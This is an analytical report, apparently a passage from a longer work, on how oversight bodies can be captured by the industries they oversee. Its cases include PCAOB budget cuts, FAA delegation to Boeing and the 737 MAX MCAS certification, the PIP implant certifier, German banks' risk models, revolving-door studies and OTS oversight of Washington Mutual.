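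The SEC then used its control over the PCAOB's budget to cut spending. In January 2026 it approved $362.1 million for the year, 9.4% less than in 2025. The levy fell by 18.4% to $306.0 million, with listed companies paying $280.3 million and broker-dealers the rest, according to *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026). The levy cut of about $69 million was nearly twice the budget cut. Money left over from 2025, when the PCAOB spent about 6% less than planned, probably explains much of the difference.

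The PCAOB chair's pay fell by 52%, to about $323,000, and the other members' pay fell by 42%, to about $317,000. The board planned to end 2026 with 817 staff, 47 fewer than a year earlier. Although a compulsory levy funds the PCAOB, the White House budget office ruled that automatic federal spending cuts apply to it. The PCAOB therefore had to hold back $20.6 million in 2026, but similar money held back in 2025 became available to offset this.

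In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, Atkins (2026) defended the cuts as fiscal discipline and wrote that the levy "functions as a tax" on the companies that pay it. He had already voted against the PCAOB's budget in 2007 over its members' salaries. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* says the board can still carry out every inspection the law requires. Lower spending may therefore reflect less waste rather than weaker oversight, but it will take several years of inspections to tell.

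Changes in policy are better evidence of political influence than the size of the budget. Only one of the four board members who prepared the 2026 budget, George Botic, appears in a photograph of an open meeting with the new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and two other new members (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB wants input on its draft strategic plan*). The new board has proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

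In November the PCAOB approved a $350 million budget for 2027, about 12% below its 2025 budget. The SEC has yet to approve it. The PCAOB's new five-year plan directs enforcement toward misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The plan could focus staff on the worst cases, but it might also leave careless audits unpunished until investors lose money.

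Audit firms do not necessarily gain from this shift. Umesh (2026) reports in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* that the SEC is also considering easing some of the audit rules introduced after Enron, and that accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees they could lose. Listed companies would benefit most clearly, because they would pay less for their audits as well as a smaller levy.

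## Aircraft certification done by the manufacturer's employees

American aircraft makers check much of their own work on behalf of their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The industry supports the FAA mainly by providing staff rather than paying fees.

An airliner needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate approves the design, and a production certificate lets the company build copies of it under an approved quality system. An airworthiness certificate confirms that each finished airplane is safe to operate. A company that changes an existing model can apply for an amended type certificate. According to the FAA, this typically takes three to five years, compared with five to nine for a new type.

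### From individual designees to a unit inside the company

The US government has delegated some aircraft certification work since the 1920s. For decades it relied largely on designees, individual engineers whom the FAA appointed to approve designs on its behalf. Their employers paid them. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a company hold this authority instead. The company sets up a unit of its own employees, who decide whether its products meet FAA rules. Boeing received its authorization in 2009.

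Boeing's unit has more than 1,000 members, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (2024). The FAA's whole certification service, which covers nearly every civil aircraft, engine and propeller in the country, has about 1,300 engineers, inspectors and other professionals.

Unit members must act independently of the company when they do the FAA's work. But Boeing selects them, pays them and can dismiss them, and their company supervisors influence their careers. The FAA can limit, suspend or end the company's authorization, and since 2022 it has had to approve each new member.

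The FAA delegates certification work because its staff is limited and the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Congress has repeatedly told it to delegate more. The agency also argues that American manufacturers would be at a disadvantage without delegation, because Europe has similar programs. It denies that companies certify themselves, arguing that it sets the rules and supervises the company units that do the work.

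### How MCAS got through certification

The Boeing 737 MAX, an update of a 1967 design, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position. These changes made the plane less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

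Boeing applied for an amended type certificate in January 2012, according to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020), which audits the FAA. Boeing mentioned MCAS at meetings with the FAA in 2012 and 2013 but focused on the engines and other changes (Insurance Journal, 2020). According to The National's *Boeing concealed key 737 Max design changes from US regulator, report says*, Boeing presented the software as a modification of the existing speed trim system, with limited range and use. Because Boeing indicated that MCAS would rarely activate, the FAA did not review it in detail. The agency later left approval of MCAS to Boeing's unit.

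Boeing had a financial reason to downplay MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million. In June 2013, Boeing employees warned that calling MCAS a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact," according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

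In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds, where test flights had shown a handling problem. The software could now move the stabilizer about four times as far each time it activated. Boeing did not submit documents to the FAA detailing the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). It also did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if part of the system failed.

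Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Courthouse News reports that FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS had changed, but the agency's certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the inspector general that they had not known.

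The FAA certified the airplane in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 falsely indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A similar fault had occurred on the same airplane the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had recognized the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the stabilizer. On March 10, 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people aboard died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

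In its review of the redesigned airplane, the FAA (2022) listed three safety issues with the original MCAS: it relied on a single sensor, it could activate repeatedly, and it had too much power over the stabilizer.

### What Boeing's unit members knew

The House committee found four cases in which unit members knew of a problem but apparently did not tell the FAA.

| Date | What unit members knew | What they did |
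|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic" | At least four members knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS as an addition to speed trim | One member agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that he told the FAA |
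| 2016 | Pilots might struggle if MCAS activated repeatedly or got false sensor data | One member raised this with Boeing colleagues, who discounted it, but did not tell the FAA |
| 2017–2018 | A warning that the airplane's two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX airplanes | One member accepted Boeing's plan to wait until 2020 to fix it |

FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to a fault like the one in the simulator within four seconds. Boeing told the committee that it had no duty to share the internal documents that mentioned the test. The committee acknowledged that not all of the four cases broke FAA rules.

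The unit's members were evidently skilled. One asked in 2015 whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS, and two years before the first crash another warned about repeated activation. They raised these concerns with Boeing colleagues who wanted to finish the airplane, and nobody was required to pass them on to the FAA. Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX later said that when he approved the 2016 redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how the test pilot had fared.

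The committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, describes the FAA as captured. Two leading Republicans on the committee emphasized that the FAA had followed its certification process at the time, according to Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020). The Department of Transportation OIG agreed in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But it found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give its members enough independence, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

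Delegation can't explain every failure. FAA flight-test staff knew about the redesign, so with better communication between its offices, the agency could have learned of it without Boeing's unit. The inspector general also blamed FAA guidance that was poorly suited to new technology in old models. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations are still listed as open, including one to update the rule on changed products.

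### Pressure on both sides

In a survey Boeing conducted in November 2016, 39% of the unit members who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure," and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey shows that perceived pressure was common at Boeing in the months before the FAA certified the MAX, but not how many members changed a decision because of it or whether members of other companies' units felt the same.

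In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid the FAA $12 million over a series of quality and compliance failures. FAA investigators had found that some members of Boeing's certification unit were representing the company's interests when they were supposed to represent the agency's. The settlement barred the two most senior people in the unit from advocating for the company.

In a draft survey of FAA employees from February 2020, 54% of respondents in the certification service said that the agency did not delegate appropriately, and 56% said that outside influence was affecting safety. Many staff thought their senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals. The House committee described a case in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. Those experts worked for the government, so taking certification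 away from Boeing's employees would not have protected them from being overruled.

### The 2020 law and its expert panel

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems like MCAS that can move the controls without a pilot's command. It also prohibits a company from interfering with its unit members, whether by harassing or threatening them to influence a decision or by assigning them other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. Interference might be harder to prove if it took the form of a pay cut the following year.

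The FAA had already set up a central office in 2019 to oversee the units, as an earlier law required, and in 2021 it had the office report directly to its head of aviation safety, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. In 2022 the FAA ordered companies to investigate every allegation of interference and report the results, and gave unit members the right to speak to FAA officials at any time. A 2024 law added annual ethics training for unit members, according to CounselStack's *49 U.S.C. · Chapter 447*.

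The 2020 law also called for an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture and its ability to do delegated work. The FAA was supposed to convene the panel within 30 days but took more than two years. The 24 members came from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines, universities and other companies with ODA units. Four members represented these companies, which had an interest in keeping delegation. Under the law, a finding needed the support of 10 members and a recommendation needed 18, so no single group could decide the outcome.

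The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews. Its February 2024 report contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations, 44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA accepted them all, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

Boeing had moved management of its unit away from the engineers who design airplanes. The panel concluded that this reduced opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them, particularly in decisions about salaries and layoffs. Some unit members rarely dealt with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. Company supervisors also took part in the annual audit of members' work for the FAA, though they controlled those members' pay and promotion.

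Some members told the panel that their bosses had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. Employees in general distrusted the promise of anonymity in Boeing's internal reporting system and preferred to tell their managers about concerns. The panel also found that managers might have to investigate safety reports from their own teams, which made some employees hesitate to file them.

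This evidence is mostly qualitative, so it can't show how often retaliation occurred, and Boeing gave the panel no measurements of whether its reforms were working. The panel also heard of pressure from the FAA, whose managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both unit members and the FAA's own Boeing oversight team, without consulting either group.

### Boeing regains the final sign-off

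The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX airplanes in 2019, after the crashes, and for 787s in 2022, because of production problems. Boeing's unit continued its other delegated work. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the unit's authorization for three years from June 1, and on September 29 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some of these airplanes, according to the FAA (2025). Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks.

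This schedule allowed an unusually good comparison, because both certifiers checked the same models from the same company. If Boeing's unit had been more lenient, it should have found fewer faults in its weeks than FAA inspectors found in theirs. The FAA (2026) reported that the two groups' production quality findings were comparable over eight months. On July 20, 2026, it returned to Boeing the authority to issue certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 airplanes.

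The result is encouraging, but the announcement gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large a difference the review could have missed. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the two sets of results and would return the work if they matched. An inspector who is lenient only when nobody is comparing results would have passed this test. The Gujarat experiment avoided part of this problem by checking some auditors' readings without warning.

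The comparison also covered only the last stage of production. Checking a finished airplane against an approved design is different from judging whether a new flight-control system is safe, and the failure with MCAS was in that judgment. The FAA has been more cautious about design. When it certified the smaller MAX-7 on August 3, 2026, after almost a decade of review, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and safety assessments (FAA, 2026).

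### Would the FAA do better alone?

The FAA delegated certification work throughout a long fall in airline accident rates. From February 2009 to January 2025, no crash of a major US passenger airline killed more than one person. Better engines, training and air traffic control contributed to this record, so it doesn't prove that delegation made flying safer. But the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that delegation is reckless. Much of the fall came before 2009, while the FAA still appointed designees individually, so the record is better evidence for delegation in general than for units that companies run themselves.

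Ending delegation would require the FAA to replace more than 1,000 people at Boeing alone. The 2020 law authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical staff. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, that would pay for 135 people. The expert panel found that experienced people were leaving both Boeing's unit and the FAA's oversight of it, so the agency might lack the skill to do the work alone even with more money.

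Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had also inappropriately influenced the FAA's own tests during the work to return the MAX to service. The tests used simulators to examine how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

A more practical reform would keep the company's engineers but give the FAA control of their pay and promotion, perhaps with a compulsory levy on manufacturers to fund it. A Boeing supervisor who disliked an engineer's decision could then no longer respond with a smaller raise, though the engineers would still have friends and future job prospects at the company.

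### Breast implants and certifiers for hire

A European maker of medical devices chooses and pays its certifier, whereas Boeing can't replace the FAA with another regulator. EU governments authorize private organizations called notified bodies to assess higher-risk devices, and a manufacturer can apply to any that handles its type of product. The governments delegate certification, as the FAA does, and the notified bodies charge the companies they assess, as credit rating agencies do.

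The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German notified body TÜV Rheinland in 1997 to assess its breast implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Meanwhile, PIP was filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The French regulator discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. About 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants.

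TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it, and PIP's founder went to prison for fraud. A government inspector could also have missed the industrial silicone if PIP had known when to hide it. However, the FDA inspected the same factory in 2000 and sent PIP a warning letter about serious manufacturing faults, while TÜV Rheinland, which PIP paid, continued to approve the plant. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA was looking at saline implants, not the silicone ones.

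In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, unless they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. A certifier that did more than the minimum would therefore have taken more of its client's time and money than a competitor might have. New EU rules adopted that year require a surprise audit at least once every five years. Manufacturers must also disclose whether another notified body has already refused to certify the device, which makes it harder for them to keep applying until they find a lenient one.

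## Regulators' reliance on industry expertise, data and staff

An oversight body that takes no money from an industry can still depend on it. It may rely on measurements that only the firms can make, advice from experts who also work for those firms, and staff who hope to work for them later. Any of these can bias its decisions, even without a bribe or a threat to its budget.

### When banks estimate their own risk

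Bank regulation shows how regulators can come to rely on industry data. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks generally prefer to hold less of it.

Basel II, an international agreement that Germany introduced in 2007, gave banks two ways to calculate how much capital they needed. Under the standard approach, an unsecured corporate loan normally had the same capital requirement however risky the borrower was. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimated the chance that each borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed.

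Supervisors had to approve each model, but many banks had more than 100, with thousands of parameters. A bank had to decide which data to use and how to weigh things that don't appear in a firm's accounts, such as the quality of its managers. Each decision could be defensible even if most of them lowered the estimate. A supervisor who had only the bank's data would struggle to prove the result was wrong.

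Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared German banks' estimates of default risk with what happened to the borrowers from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the model-based approach to capital requirements. These banks moved their loans to it in stages, as supervisors approved the models. They also estimated default risk for the loans still waiting, but those estimates did not affect their capital requirements.

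| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew the real risk. But Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates, and could do so for only some of the loans.

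Because the two groups of borrowers might also have differed, Behn and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from several banks at once. A firm's chance of default should be the same whichever bank estimates it. Yet for the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22–29% lower when they affected the bank's capital. For a typical borrower, that gap changed the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same firm.

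If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The gap persisted through the recovery, so the recession at the start of the period can't explain all of it. The estimates that didn't affect capital were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterward.

Behn and colleagues found that the underestimation was worse for loans made just after the reform than for loans made just before it. Banks didn't cut their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new approach. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, but suggest that the models became less reliable once capital depended on them. For example, bank staff may have had less reason to record their doubts about a borrower's managers. The supervisor would then receive figures that were too low.

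### Experts who also work for the industry

A regulator with enough experts of its own could challenge such figures, but it may not be able to hire them because the industry can often pay more. In *Complexity, capacity, and capture*, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that on complex issues, an agency without enough expertise must either decide without the industry's help and risk a serious mistake, or rely on what firms tell it and accept policies closer to what they want.

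Mark Calabria concludes in ProMarket that simpler rules would reduce the industry's influence, because regulators would need less help to understand the issue. But simple rules can encourage risk-taking. Before Basel II, banks sorted loans into a few broad classes, each with a fixed capital requirement. A bank could earn more by choosing the riskiest loans in a class, since they needed no more capital than the safest.

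Supervisors can also get used to deferring to the firms they oversee. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to investigate how it supervised banks. According to ProMarket, Beim reported that a number of people thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and had been less forceful in following up problems as a result. The supervisors appeared to respond more to prestige and social influences, and didn't seem to be seeking money or jobs. Beim gathered these opinions after a financial crisis, when people had good reason to look for failings, so his review is better evidence of the New York Fed's culture than of that culture's effect on any decision.

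Votes on new drugs provide more systematic evidence about outside experts. The FDA often asks a committee of specialists whether the evidence supports a drug, though it doesn't have to follow their advice. Specialists in a disease often consult for the companies that develop treatments for it. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members from 1997 to 2011.

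Members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. But members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with no ties. Dependence on one company therefore seems to matter more than familiarity with the industry. The study can't show that the ties changed anyone's vote, since a company may invite experts who already believe in its drug.

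Votes by committee members with financial conflicts may seldom decide the result. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, studied FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one participant disclosed a conflict in 73% of meetings, but excluding the conflicted members would not have reversed any of the votes studied. That calculation doesn't account for any influence those members had on their colleagues during the discussion.

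### Whether a future job makes officials lenient or tough

Staff at oversight bodies often leave to work in the industry they oversaw. An official who hopes to do so may go easy on potential employers. But if those employers want skill, careful or aggressive work may impress them more. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 Moody's analysts who rated 24,406 structured products between 2000 and 2009. Of them, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold products rated by Moody's. A separate Moody's team corrected ratings afterward, so Kempf could measure each analyst's accuracy by how much correction their ratings needed.

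Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues doing similar work were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be hired by one of these banks. The result also held when Kempf measured accuracy by investors' actual losses, which Moody's staff could not influence.

The banks might have hired the most able analysts. Kempf tested whether the same analyst became more accurate when a bank job became more likely, either because banks were hiring more or because analysts who had joined Moody's in the same year were leaving for banks. A one standard deviation rise in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38–44%. However, analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were also more likely to get a job at that bank. The prospect of a job seems to have made analysts more careful overall but more generous to particular banks.

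*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found similar favoritism among analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. With other agencies' ratings as the benchmark, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before leaving, but not those of other companies. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in ratings.

Some of the strongest evidence of leniency by government employees concerns patent examiners. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether to grant a patent and how much it covers. Many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors, where the pay is usually much higher. The firm's name appears on the examiner's correspondence, so the examiner knows which possible employer a decision will please.

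Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied more than a million patent applications. Patent examiners who left for law firms had granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. These examiners were also more lenient toward other firms in the same ZIP code, where they might have hoped to work too. The favoritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

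The patents that examiners granted to firms that later hired them received 21–27% fewer citations, a common sign of lower quality, which suggests that examiners did not favor these firms for having better applications. Examiners also could not easily choose strong applications from these firms, because the patent office assigns applications within each technical group almost at random.

Examiners might also have come to like certain firms and later joined them without having planned to. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann used the location of each examiner's university, which predicted where the examiner would later work. Examiners who left for law firms had been more lenient toward firms near their old university, while those who stayed at the patent office had not.

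Lawyers who left the SEC for firms that often defended clients against it had been tougher while at the SEC, according to *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014). The paper tracked the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. About 31% left for private law firms. When the future employer was at the 75th percentile for the number of cases it defended against the SEC, instead of the median, damages were 28% higher and the lawyers were more likely to charge the chief executive personally.

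However, some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, or later joined firms with many former SEC employees. The study covers only cases the SEC filed, so it would miss any investigation a lawyer dropped as a favor to a future employer. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms obtained about the same results as their colleagues.

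*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used about 34,000 online résumés of people who had worked for US bank regulators to study when they left for the private sector. More left when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer would be expected to leave then if supervisors were trading leniency for jobs.

This evidence compares totals for states and years, so it doesn't rule out favors by individuals, as Lucca and colleagues acknowledge. Strict enforcement may also make banks more eager to hire people who understand the rules. Regulators could then gain from making rules complicated, because their knowledge of the rules would be worth more. Lucca and colleagues call this "regulatory schooling." It would worsen the problem McCarty describes, since complexity increases an agency's need for outside expertise.

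The findings are more consistent than they appear, because these officials had different favors to offer. A patent examiner can grant a valuable patent to a future employer's client. An SEC lawyer who goes easy on a company does little for a law firm that isn't defending it, and that firm may value a reputation for winning more. Leniency is therefore most likely when the official's decision directly benefits a particular future employer.

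Kempf suggests that overseers could ban analysts from joining companies they had recently rated, but let them join others in the industry. This would preserve more of the analysts' incentive to do good work than a general ban would. The approach has a limit, since the patent examiners also favored nearby firms that never hired them. Any ban could make recruitment harder, and keeping staff is already difficult. About 88% of the people who joined a bank regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later.

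### Secondments

Secondment is a temporary posting from a firm to a regulator or the reverse, so an employee on secondment already knows who the next employer will be. A conflict of interest can arise from who pays the employee's salary, who writes the next appraisal, and what access the employee keeps after returning.

Paying seconded staff with public money removes only part of their conflict of interest. Britain's Foreign Office says that people posted to it remain employees of their home organization, and that it reimburses the organization for their salaries. Their long-term careers still depend on that organization, much as the careers of Boeing's delegated engineers depend on Boeing.

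In 2014 Britain's FCA took 25 people on secondment from the four largest accounting firms and sent them five of its own staff, according to Accountancy Age's *FCA defends secondments with ‘Big Four’ accountants* (2015). The FCA said the exchanges brought critical skills to both sides. Its predecessor, the FSA, had paid nearly half a million pounds in one year for 32 people from accounting firms, law firms and a bank, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA pay half a million pounds for firms’ secondees* (2010). That is less than £16,000 each, so either the secondments were short or the employers paid some of the cost.

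Government bodies sometimes take staff on loan from the firms they oversee, and the firm may pay the full salary. Britain's energy ministry listed an employee of Centrica, the owner of British Gas, as its head of grid management strategy for two years from June 2012, and the ministry paid none of the salary (DECC, 2013). The employee helped plan the network on which Centrica and its competitors relied. In Australia, the securities regulator placed an employee of ANZ, a bank that sold financial advice, in its financial advisers unit for a year, according to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Answers to Questions on Notice*.

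None of this shows that a secondee changed a decision. Britain's finance ministry says that everyone posted to the government must follow the Civil Service Code, which requires objectivity and impartiality (HM Treasury (2026)). But the secondee's employer still decides their next promotion. A stronger safeguard would be to keep secondees away from matters that affect their employers and from confidential inspection plans. KPMG got such plans by recruiting from its overseer, but a firm that lends an employee to its regulator could get them when the employee returns.

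The public often can't find out the terms of these secondments. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, refused to release information about people seconded to it until the information commissioner ordered it to (ICO, *Ofgem*, 2023). The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud, later declined to reveal where its secondees came from or whether it paid them, saying this was personal data (SFO).

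### Knowledge that the overseer can check

Industry knowledge is useful to a regulator that can check it independently. If the regulator has to take a firm's claim on trust, the firm also gains influence over the regulator's decision.

The German banks offer some evidence that outside checks matter. They underestimated risk less for borrowers that had a rating from an outside agency. This finding is tentative because only 0.1% of the borrowers in the study had such a rating. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were reluctant to report a low estimate when a supervisor could compare it with the outside rating. Even a biased rating could be useful, as long as it came from someone with no stake in the bank's capital requirement.

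Supervisors could also check a bank's estimates against other banks' estimates for the same borrower, which the German central bank, the source of the researchers' data, already collected. Comparing them could expose a bank whose estimates were unusually low, but not an error that all the banks shared. Defaults could reveal a shared error, but only after the banks had made the loans.

Overseers can also check people's judgments. For example, a second patent examiner could review a sample of decisions without seeing which law firm filed the applications.

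If an overseer has no good way to check a firm's claim, it can limit how much the firm gains from making it. Basel III, the agreement that followed Basel II, restricts banks' modeling choices and limits how far their models can reduce the capital they must hold. As a result, a bank whose loans are safe may have to hold more capital than their risk warrants.

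## Dependence on a few payers as a warning sign

Revenue concentration is the degree to which an overseer's income comes from a few of the entities it oversees. If a single payer supplies half of that income, one strict decision could force the overseer to lay off staff. An overseer with a thousand small payers can offend any one of them with little risk to its budget.

The simplest measures of dependence are the largest payer's share and the combined share of the top three. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, takes every payer into account. It is the sum of the squares of the payers' percentage shares. An overseer with ten equal payers has an index of 10 × 10², or 1,000. An overseer with one payer at 55% and nine at 5% has an index of 55² + 9 × 5², or 3,250. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal payers that would produce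 the same result, which is about three for the second overseer, even though it has ten payers.

| Who pays the overseer | Largest share | Top three | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal payers | 10% | 30% | 1,000 |
| One payer at 55%, nine at 5% | 55% | 65% | 3,250 |
| Ten equal payers, four of them with the same owner | 40% | 60% | 2,200 |

The index can hide an important payer. If the largest payer supplies 15% of the funding and hundreds of tiny payers supply the rest, the index is just over 225, compared with 1,000 for ten equal payers. The largest payer's share is a better guide to what one payer could do alone, and the combined share of the top three is a better guide to what a few could do together.

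### What a payer's exit would cost

A large share gives a payer this kind of influence only if it might take the money elsewhere. Suppose an overseer has annual revenue R, a payer supplies a share s of it, and a strict decision adds p to the chance that the payer leaves. Strictness then costs the overseer p × s × R on average. Leniency costs it an expected penalty, which is the chance that someone exposes the leniency multiplied by the resulting fines, damages and lost business. An overseer that cares only about money will be lenient when

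p × s × R > expected penalty.

Suppose, using invented figures, that R is $100 million, p is 0.3 and the expected penalty is $5 million. A payer with a 55% share puts $16.5 million at stake, which is more than the penalty, so leniency is financially better for the overseer. With a 10% share, only $3 million is at stake, and strictness is better. The amount at stake and the penalty are equal at a share of 16.7%.

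That tipping point is sensitive to the assumptions. If a payer that left would otherwise have stayed for five years, the loss is five times as large and the tipping point falls to 3.3%. If the overseer can cut its costs when it loses the work, it loses only the profit, so the tipping point rises.

Under a compulsory levy, p is close to zero. If it were 0.01, even the 55% payer would put only $550,000 at stake, so its share alone is weak evidence of the overseer's incentives. But a large payer is usually a large company, and it can threaten an overseer in ways the formula doesn't include. It can lobby legislators to cut the overseer's budget or powers, challenge its decisions in court, or hire its best staff.

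### Washington Mutual and its regulator

Washington Mutual (WaMu) was an American savings bank, or thrift, with about $300 billion in assets. Its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), was a federal agency funded by fees from the thrifts it oversaw, and WaMu was the largest of them. In a hearing recorded in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the Treasury's inspector general testified that WaMu supplied as much as 15% of the agency's fee revenue. The subcommittee later reported that WaMu paid at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12–15% of OTS revenue.

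WaMu could also leave OTS by converting from a thrift to a national or state bank, which would give it a different main regulator and end its fees to OTS. Countrywide, the lender WaMu saw as its strongest competitor, moved its bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to OTS in 2007.

Between 2004 and 2008, OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at WaMu and its subprime lender, Long Beach. The agency took no enforcement action over the bank's safety until 2008. In a 2007 email, OTS director John Reich called WaMu's chief executive "my largest constituent," a phrase he later explained as a habit from working in Congress.

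In July 2008, Reich wrote to the same executive that OTS had decided to require a memorandum of understanding, an agreement to correct the bank's problems. He apologized for delivering the news by email and admitted that OTS almost always required such a memorandum from banks with WaMu's rating. The agency then took two more months to impose it. On September 25, WaMu became the largest American bank to fail up to that time.

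The fees are only one possible explanation. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed senior officials who didn't support their examiners, a culture of deference to bank managers, and a belief that short-term profits excused risky lending. It added only that conflicts of interest "may" have made OTS less willing to act. Examiners said they found it hard to lower WaMu's rating while its loans were making money, although under the agency's handbook they were not supposed to wait for losses.

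OTS was also lenient toward IndyMac, a thrift with about a tenth of WaMu's assets. It found numerous problems at IndyMac but gave it high ratings until shortly before it failed in July 2008. IndyMac mattered much less to OTS's budget than WaMu did, so WaMu's share of the fees was probably not the main cause of the leniency. OTS seems to have been lenient in general, perhaps because any thrift could switch to another regulator.

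WaMu also paid its backup regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), $51 million in insurance premiums from 2003 to 2008. But the FDIC recognized how serious WaMu's risks were before OTS did, and pressed for a lower rating. It had much more to lose from leniency, since it estimated that WaMu's failure could cost its insurance fund $41.5 billion. WaMu would also still have had to pay for deposit insurance if it had changed regulators. However, the FDIC considered its own enforcement powers too cumbersome and never used them against WaMu.

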